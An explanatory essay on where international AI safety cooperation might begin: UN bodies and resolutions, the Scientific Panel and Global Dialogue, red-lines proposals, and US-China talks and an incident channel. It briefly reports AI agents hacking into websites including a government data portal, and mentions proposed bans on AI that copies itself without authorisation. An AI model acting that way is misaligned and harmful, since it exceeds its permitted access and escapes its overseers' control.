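# The United Nations and international cooperation on AI safety: the case for it and the doubts

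## The parts of the United Nations that deal with AI

AI safety cooperation is joint work by governments to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but people use them nearly everywhere, so a model may affect a country whose government has no power over it. Governments disagree about where cooperation should start. Some favor the United Nations (UN), where almost every country has a seat. Others want an agreement between the United States and China, or prefer small groups of countries that choose one another.

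International cooperation on AI safety covers quite different activities. In shared testing, specialists from several governments examine the same model, for instance to find out whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 states and the European Union took a step towards this by endorsing the Bletchley Declaration and agreeing that policies on AI risk should include safety testing. In an incident warning, one government tells the others, for example, that a model has helped intruders break into a hospital's computers and that they should check theirs. Common standards are precautions that developers in every participating country follow. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and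 Trustworthy* (2024), an analysis published by the American Society of International Law, counts the code and the Bletchley Declaration among a "dizzying array" of non-binding initiatives.

In 2021, the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, agreed that nobody should ever use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, the practice of ranking citizens by their conduct. But Inter Press Service pointed out in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) that some of those members have a known record of using AI for mass surveillance.

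### What each body can legally do

"The UN" can mean an assembly of states, a council of fifteen states, a civil service or a group of separate agencies, and these bodies have very different legal powers.

All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Its resolutions are recommendations, which states can legally ignore. The main exception is the UN's own budget, which the Assembly approves and members are legally obliged to fund through dues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations System*. The Assembly can therefore set up a body on AI and pay for it out of dues, but it cannot oblige a government to test a model or share what it knows about one.

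The Security Council can make decisions that bind all UN members, who agree to carry them out under Article 25 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. *Chapter V* of the Charter, which covers the Council, also sets its voting rule. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and the agreement of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Any of the five can veto such a decision by voting against it, or abstain to let it pass without supporting it.

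In principle the Council could declare some use of AI a threat to international peace and impose rules on everyone. But the two countries with the leading AI developers both hold a veto, so the Council cannot bind either of them against its will. When a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly's president must call a meeting on the dispute, under a procedure that Liechtenstein introduced in 2022 (United Nations, *How does a Security Council resolution get adopted?*). The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, but it cannot order them.

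The Secretariat is the UN's staff. Its head, the Secretary-General, has more influence than authority. António Guterres, who has held the post since 2017, can appoint advisers, publish reports and press governments in public. He cannot put a draft resolution before the Assembly. According to *Action Phase*, part of a UN guide to staging model UN conferences, only a member state or the Assembly's president can do that. He also owes his job to the Assembly, which appoints him on the Security Council's recommendation.

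The specialised agencies are separate organisations that work with the UN. Congressional Research Service (2021) counted 15 of them, each with its own constitution, membership and budget. Two matter most for AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), in Geneva, deals with information and communication technologies and hosts a series of summits called AI for Good. UNESCO, in Paris, works on ethics. UN members do not have to belong to every agency, and in 2021 the United States did not belong to three of them, including UNESCO. UNESCO and the UN each had 193 members that year, but the two lists of countries were different.

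States can also create legal duties by treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. The first binding treaty on AI came from outside the UN, when the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, adopted a convention in May 2024. Its parties must take measures to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A treaty may never take effect, even after states agree on its text. States opened the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in 1996, and the United Nations still describes it as not in force, although a commission in Vienna promotes it and builds up its verification system, which checks that states do what they agreed to do.

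### Voting and the consensus rule

The General Assembly decides ordinary questions by simple majority, while peace and security, the budget and a few other matters need a two-thirds majority. It adopts roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions by consensus, which the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* defines as adoption without a vote. A single state can therefore prevent consensus by asking for a vote, even if the other 192 accept the text.

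Adoption by consensus is weaker than unanimity. A state can dislike parts of a text, let it pass, and put its reservations on the record afterwards. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said in March 2024 that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice" on AI, which implies more agreement than the procedure requires.

The habit is practical, because a recommendation has no legal force and states are more likely to act on one they helped to word. But it also gives leverage to a state that holds out, because the sponsors will make concessions to avoid a vote. The amount of leverage depends on whether a vote is possible. In the Assembly, a state that pushes too hard risks a vote that it will lose, and the majority may then take back its concessions.

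Some conferences, by rule or tradition, do not vote on matters of substance. They use a strict consensus rule, under which any participating state can block a text by objecting. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), work this way. The political scientist Michal Natorski, who followed AI diplomacy up to mid-2025, found in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus, among others, consistently opposed AI-related resolutions in the General Assembly. Any one of them could have blocked those texts under a strict consensus rule, but in the Assembly they could only force a vote.

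### From the UNESCO recommendation to the Global Digital Compact

UNESCO's members asked for a text on AI ethics in 2019 and adopted one on 23 November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. The resulting *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers eleven policy areas, starting with ethical impact assessment and including data, gender, culture, education and health. It asks states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", but the negotiations were still hard. According to Natorski, Russia and Iran repeatedly tried to obstruct them because they wanted each state to keep control of its own regulation. The United States was present only as an observer.

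The Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Britain, which then held the presidency, called the meeting. According to the UN's official summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned of a risk of human extinction from AI in both the near and the long term. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that there were no agreed standards for testing AI systems for misuse or safety flaws. Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity on AI. The meeting was a debate and ended without a resolution. Britain's foreign secretary used it to announce an AI safety summit outside the UN that autumn, which became the Bletchley meeting.

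The United States proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reports that 123 other countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution aims to close the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not, and to encourage governments to regulate AI at home, including by preventing and reducing risks before anyone deploys a system. According to the American Society of International Law's analysis, it sets out goals and principles but creates no rules, starts no work on a treaty and proposes no international body.

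China followed on 1 July with its own resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Capacity-building is help for countries that lack the computing power, skills or institutions to use and oversee AI. The resolution calls for training, shared laboratories, finance and the transfer of technology on agreed terms. It supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation, not in safety. The text had more than 140 sponsors and American support. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's ambassador thanked the United States for its part and then attacked a proposed US rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The United States and Morocco went on to lead one "group of friends" at the UN, and China and Zambia another. Natorski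 puts the first at about 70 countries and the second at about 80, and sees a tendency to split between richer and poorer states.

Guterres appointed an advisory body of experts. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles from governments and companies, but no global framework connecting them. Only a few states took part in the most important of these.

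In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. States negotiated amendments until the day of approval. Each government can carry out the Compact in line with its own circumstances and policies, but states committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue. Guterres called the Compact the first universal agreement on AI governance when he launched that dialogue a year later (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). UNESCO's recommendation could also be described that way, although the United States was not a UNESCO member when the others adopted it.

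### Resolution 79/325

The Compact left the details open, and states spent much of the following year settling them. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), again without a vote. The resolution set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

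The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly appoints them on the Secretary-General's recommendation. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The Panel must assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and issue one summary report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. Guterres has called the Panel an early warning system. It looks poorly suited to passing on incident warnings that governments would need within hours, because it produces only one report a year, optional thematic briefs and at most two updates to the Assembly.

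The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of seven listed subjects, which also include capacity-building, human rights and open-source software. The meeting produces a summary written by its two co-chairs, not a negotiated text. The closest the process comes to negotiation is a consultation that the second Dialogue's co-chairs must hold with governments after taking office. They must seek "common understandings" on priorities, which then feed into a review of the Compact.

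The Assembly confined the resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, as it had done with both resolutions of 2024. This excludes some of the uses that speakers in the Security Council found most alarming. The Assembly also gave neither the Panel nor the Dialogue any power to inspect a laboratory, test a model or demand information from a company.

The Secretary-General must support both bodies "within existing resources", and the Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions and disclose them publicly. For the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the UN formed a joint secretariat from Guterres's office, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, ITU and UNESCO, according to the United Nations (2026). The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. States will review the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session,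 which opens that September, and may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

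## The case for starting at the United Nations

People who argue that AI safety cooperation should begin at the UN want a starting point that every country shares. They seldom claim that the UN could force the United States or China to do anything. Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 by saying that most countries "have had no say" in decisions that will shape their futures. According to AFP's *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* (2026), he asked for common methods to evaluate and verify risks.

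His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, explained the idea in more detail before an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown in November 2026. Interviewed by Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, he ruled out uniform global regulation. He would settle for features that national systems could share, such as common terminology, evaluations whose results governments can compare, openness about serious incidents and near misses, and safeguards that outsiders can verify.

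*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) goes further and proposes a UN platform with a General Assembly mandate. The platform would set standards, oversee how states apply them and gradually create legal obligations through conventions. Zeng is the scientist who warned the Security Council about extinction in 2023, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh works at the University of Cambridge. They led the study for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, and most of the people who wrote it work at Chinese institutes. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. A framework convention is a broad treaty that lays down principles and sets up institutions, like the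 UN's convention on climate change. Turkey's president made a similar request at the same session, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

These are all views about where cooperation ought to start. Some of the UN's own officials are much less confident that it will start there.

### Harm that crosses borders

A company in one country can release a model that someone in a second country uses to attack computers in a third, whose government has no authority over the company or the attacker. If every state but one has decent safeguards, attackers can work from that one. A gap anywhere therefore matters to everyone, and only a forum that includes every country has a chance of closing all the gaps.

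Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh support this with figures from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 attacks between July 2023 and June 2024. Only 322 of those, about 3 per cent, affected more than one EU member state, though an attack on a single country can come from abroad. Still, the figures cover cyberattacks in general and are weak evidence that harm from AI needs a worldwide response.

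The argument depends on the least careful country determining how safe the others are, which is doubtful for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. A few companies create those abilities, so a good check before release would protect people everywhere, including in countries that never signed an agreement. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) describes how an American export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the US Commerce Department allowed about a hundred American institutions to have it. Accascina objects to one government holding that much power over a technology that affects the whole world, but the episode is also evidence that a government with authority over a developer can act quickly without asking 192 others.

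That power is weaker over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, as The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out. Beijing could insist on tests before release, but it could not recall a model afterwards, so the safeguards would then depend on the country where somebody runs it.

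Gill also replies that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards, not only in frontier laboratories. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, gives the examples of a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. These harms are serious but mostly local, and a national government with enough skilled staff could deal with many of them by itself.

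Cross-border harm is a much stronger reason for a universal forum in some cases than in others. The argument is weaker for the dangers of frontier models, which spread widely but begin in few places, and for the harms Orembo describes, which begin nearly everywhere but spread less. It is strongest for the misuse of freely downloadable models, which can begin anywhere and reach anywhere. It is also strong for incident warnings, because any country might be the first to notice a problem.

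### The countries outside every other forum

In 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body measured how many countries the other forums leave out. It took seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which UN members took part in each:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries
- the G20's AI principles
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention
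- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
- a G7 ministers' statement
- the Bletchley Declaration
- the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley

Of the 193 UN members, 118 took part in none of the seven, and most of those are developing countries. Seven countries took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

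The count is rough because it treats signing a declaration and drafting a treaty as equal, and it includes the G7 and G20, which most countries could not have joined. It also leaves out regional work such as the African Union's AI strategy, so a country on none of the seven lists may still have worked on AI with its neighbours. But a different sample would probably give a similar result, because some of the forums closest to frontier models are among the smallest. The network of AI safety institutes agreed at Seoul includes ten countries and the EU, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*.

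Governments outside these groups have complained. Orembo reports that at the Global Dialogue a delegate from Pakistan said a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and that South Africa demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister argued that evidence about AI's risks will be concentrated where AI infrastructure is. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

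Excluding states from rule-making is unfair, and it may also make people less safe. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that rules are legitimate only if those who must comply had some part in shaping them. States are presumably more willing to enforce a rule they helped to write.

But most of the 118 would have little to comply with, because the rules that matter most for frontier models would bind developers in the United States and China, whose governments are already in a strong position to shape them. Barbados, for example, has a good claim to a seat under a different principle, that people exposed to a risk should have a say in it. But that principle is about fairness and gives no reason to expect the developers to comply. The argument from compliance is better for rules that every state would have to apply, such as a duty to report incidents.

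A seat may also bring little influence. When an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could offer poorer countries more than "a performative seat at the table", she began by conceding that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, calls this one of the most honest admissions of the week. Representatives of 170 countries attended the first Dialogue, according to Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. But Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* had warned that the meeting could be well attended and generally ignored unless it ended with a short list of tasks, people responsible for them and regular reporting.

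Including every country also changes what the talks are about. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, was on the team that negotiated the Global Digital Compact. She told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that some developing countries resisted language on AI safety because, with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in mind, they suspected it was a way to deny them the technology. Dwan now sees growing agreement that states should discuss safety and risk management, but she calls it very new. The Bridgetown summit, which was about safety, ended with a call for investment in AI capacity in developing countries. Someone worried mainly about engineered pandemics might reasonably fear that a universal forum will be late to address them.

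### A convenor that rivals can accept

Two governments that distrust each other have trouble even arranging a meeting. The one that issues the invitation appears more in need of a deal, and the other suspects that the agenda favours the host. A neutral convenor can invite both and circulate a draft that neither of them wrote. Each side can then concede a point to the convenor without seeming to give in to its rival.

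Balakrishnan regards this lack of trust as the basic obstacle. He suggested starting with scientific cooperation, arguing that governments can compare methods of testing AI while still disagreeing about how to regulate it. The Toda Peace Institute cites the non-proliferation treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. A convenor also does not need everyone's agreement. *Governing the Machine*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, quotes Nur Laiq as saying that the Secretary-General's job is to create political space, and that the UN can look for overlapping interests among blocs and informal groups.

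For this to work, both rivals have to see the UN as neutral, and they must also lack an easier way to talk.

How neutral the proposal for a UN-centred system looks depends partly on the reader. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh criticise export controls and "technological blockades", and argue that bilateral agreements and rules made by "small cliques" weaken international cooperation. The United States is the country best known for restricting exports of AI chips, and China officially supports a central role for the UN. An American official could easily see the proposal as China's side of the argument, whatever its merits.

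Washington and Beijing have found an easier way to talk about AI. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the Indian Express. But in the Security Council, the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI. A neutral venue also doesn't by itself make it possible to check whether countries are keeping an agreement. Talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, according to the Toda Peace Institute.

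The case for a neutral convenor looks stronger for other countries than for the two rivals, the United States and China. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia may be reluctant to trust an American assessment of a Chinese model, or a Chinese assessment of an American one. It has less reason to distrust a forty-member UN panel on which no country has more than two seats.

### Agencies, procedures and staff

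Creating an international organisation takes time, and the UN already has several that work on AI. Dwan traces this work to 2013, when a UN human rights expert raised the problem of autonomous weapons. The Human Rights Council has passed resolutions on AI since 2019. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also cite UNESCO's ethics work, ITU's technical standards and the Compact. They would build their platform on the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill heads. They would also borrow methods such as the scientific assessments of the UN's climate panel, the peer review that states carry out under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and the emergency procedures in the World Health Organization's health regulations.

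All this saves time only if the UN has what AI safety requires, and Accascina argues that it does not. No international body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, a process for evaluating training runs, or a shared system for reporting incidents across borders. It is the British and American governments that test frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. In his view, the UN works only on what happens to AI once it arrives in a country and has no presence where companies make it.

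The original version of the essay, PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), proposes that the UN assemble a small evaluation unit from things it already owns, such as its International Computing Centre. The companies would extend to this unit the agreements they already honour in London and Washington. The plan is modest and probably depends more on the companies than on the UN, since they would have to let in a third set of examiners.

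Having many agencies can also make it unclear who should act. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh concede that AI work is spread over too many parts of the UN and want a mechanism to coordinate it. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* gives the example of the Security Council's 2026 meeting on the dangers of AI, where many members said that the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN bodies. The same article points out that governments can create new organisations quickly when they are worried enough. Outside the UN, they set up the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, in 1989. Using existing UN agencies may therefore save less time than it seems to.

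Even people who want to use the existing agencies disagree. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an article in a Yale journal, opposes one broad AI organisation because the UN's divided membership would hamper it, and recommends separate initiatives inside each agency. Separate initiatives would avoid one large dispute, but they would not reduce the fragmentation that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh criticise.

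### Outlasting the leaders who make a deal

An understanding between two presidents may lapse when one leaves office, whereas a UN process has a legal mandate, a secretariat and a date for its next meeting. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that the Assembly created the Global Dialogue by resolution, so a new Secretary-General cannot abolish it alone. Gill's calendar for 2027 already includes the second Dialogue in May, a Swiss summit on AI in June and a G20 summit in Britain in December, although only the Dialogue is a UN meeting.

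Guterres is stepping down after ten years, which will test whether the process can run without a committed leader. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical. The choice would matter less if the process didn't depend on the leader's commitment. Chatham House sees a risk that the next Secretary-General will give the Dialogue a lower priority. The review of the Compact will follow within about a year of the handover.

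A deeper difficulty is that a new government can withdraw from its predecessor's commitments, even if the meetings that produced them continue. In 2021 many countries agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, and Trump pulled the United States out of the deal as soon as he returned to office, according to IPS Journal. The OECD is not part of the UN, but a UN agreement would face the same risk. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore propose regular public assessments of each country's compliance, so that withdrawing would at least do some damage to its reputation.

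Bilateral arrangements can also last. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 outlived the Soviet Union. An arrangement's survival seems to depend on whether both sides keep finding it useful. A UN mandate can't ensure that they will, but it does guarantee them a place to resume talks after a few bad years.

### From "should" to "will": the red lines appeal

People who accept most of these arguments may still expect safety measures to come from outside the UN. When the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new arrangements "mostly powerless" but said they could set agendas. In July 2026, Baerbock told governments not to wait for a structure that all 193 members accept before protecting children from AI. That same month, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a US-led forum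 on advanced AI. His article did not mention the UN, as NUS's *We Can't Wait for an AI Crisis Before Taking Action* points out.

Interest in AI has grown at the UN. By Gill's count, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the Assembly in September 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. But mentioning AI in a speech doesn't commit a country to anything, and an appeal launched in 2025 is a better indication of how strong the interest is.

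In late September 2025 the Security Council and the General Assembly held a series of meetings on AI. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes them as part of a major UN effort to consider possible curbs. On 22 September, as leaders gathered in New York, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that governments forbid whatever its benefits. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcing it. They left the choice of red lines to governments, though the organisers suggested some, including bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation. The organisers chose to publish the call during the UN's busiest week, but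 it did not specify a forum for the negotiations.

Others then took up the phrase "red lines". In March 2026 Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* recommended that governments prepare treaty texts containing agreed red lines, ready to adopt quickly after a crisis. Guterres made red lines one of his four priorities at the Global Dialogue in July, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. Two prominent supporters of the call, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, now co-chair the Scientific Panel, although its mandate does not let it recommend red lines.

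Governments came closest to responding in September 2026, when Finland and Norway led a group of about twenty countries, joined by the European Union, in calling for human control over frontier AI. The group wanted compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee the most capable systems. It announced this during the Assembly's high-level week, but its members had chosen one another, and the United States, China and India did not sign. At the end of the Bridgetown summit in November, five weeks before the signatories' deadline, Guterres was still asking member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks, and he gave them another year.

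## The case for starting with an agreement between the United States and China

The framework that Guterres asked for at Bridgetown would do little about frontier models unless the United States and China accepted it. One proposal is for the two governments to reach an understanding first and let other countries join later. By the time of the Bridgetown summit, the two governments had spent much of 2026 talking about AI.

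### Most of the computing power

Developers train frontier models on huge clusters of specialised chips, so the location of the clusters roughly indicates which governments could supervise the training. The Scientific Panel's first report puts 75 per cent of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers in the United States and 15 per cent in China. An agreement between the two would therefore cover about 90 per cent of this computing power, and adding any third country would extend that by at most 10 percentage points.

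These shares are based on where the machines are, but Chinese companies also rent capacity in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The US Commerce Department restricted the practice in November 2026. Wherever it continues, anyone checking on a Chinese training run may need help from a third government.

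The United States also has five times China's computing power, so it has little reason to accept equal limits, and China may see any limit as a way of keeping it in second place. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, sees a parallel in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating while it is behind.

A better reason to start with these two countries is that each is the other's main reason to hurry. An American company that delays a model for testing worries mainly about losing ground to China. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's tests and safeguards will assume the worst. If so, sharing information about those tests could ease the pressure to hurry, even without a promise from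 either government.

### What gets easier with two parties

The most obvious advantage of starting with two governments is that bargaining is easier. The United States and China have one relationship to manage, while 193 governments form 18,528 possible pairs, many with quarrels of their own. Each of the two can also make its own restraint depend on the other's. If China stopped testing models before release, the United States could stop too, and both would know this in advance. In a large group, a state that quietly stops complying may hope that nobody will end the whole agreement over it.

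Secrets are also easier to keep when fewer governments share them. A test of whether a model can help someone design a pathogen may itself reveal something about how to do it. If, for illustration, each government had a 2 per cent chance of leaking what it learned, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4 per cent with two governments and about 98 per cent with 193.

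But that arithmetic leaves out who the other party is. Either government would probably rather see a secret reach almost any other country than its chief rival, and in these talks the rival is the only other participant. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint safety research might make models more capable, expose sensitive information, or let one side plant a hidden weakness in software that both use. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be among the safer subjects. They also give an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

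Verification should be easier because most of the large clusters are in the United States and China, and the two governments could give each other's inspectors equal access. But a two-country agreement has no third party to settle a dispute. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. The promise was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. An agreement between two rivals would probably work better if it covered things that inspectors can count, such as the chips in a building.

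### Geneva, and a sentence about nuclear weapons

The first official talks on AI between the two governments took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked mainly on technology policy, led the American team. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* attributes the difference between the teams to what each government wanted. American officials wanted to discuss specific dangers, such as autonomous weapons and AI-assisted biological warfare, separately from the rest of the relationship. China saw the talks as mainly about its relations with the United States, and its leaders were unwilling to leave that subject to technical experts.

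Each government had therefore sent people suited to the meeting it wanted. The discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution analysis (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American controls on chip exports. Many Chinese experts regarded the risks of AI as distant, while export controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

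Six months later, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Accounts of this differ. Bucknall and colleagues describe an agreement to also keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems. That would be a much larger commitment, since armed forces could use AI to detect missiles while a person still decided whether to fire. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a smaller step, in which neither side's restraint depended on the other's and the only things to negotiate were the timing and context of the announcement.

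MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of the talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping such models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, a much vaguer description.

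### The incident channel

On 20 September 2026, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

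After the visit, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

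A recent accident shows how the channel might be useful. OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. A prompt call might help, provided the government making it already knew what its companies' agents had done.

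Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The answer affects who should take the call, since a finance ministry could help with a crash but might know nothing about an intrusion. Public statements do not specify who staffs either end or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

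Even with named staff and a clear definition, a call might still go unanswered. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel regards this as a warning about an AI hotline. The case for the channel is stronger for accidents that cause little embarrassment than for a serious crisis, when one side may prefer to stay silent while it works out what happened.

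### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the yearly summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

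Those versions don't mean the same thing. A drone that picks its own target would break a rule about any military decision, but it could comply with a rule about launching major operations if a general had ordered the attack.

The Chinese account does not mention a military agreement. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", which would cover civilian AI as well. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting contains a military agreement either. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor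 compliance.

The two leaders may well have agreed on the principle, which is easy to accept. But so far the main record of that understanding is one official's recollection in a television interview. The 2024 statement was narrower but more specific, with both presidents affirming that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

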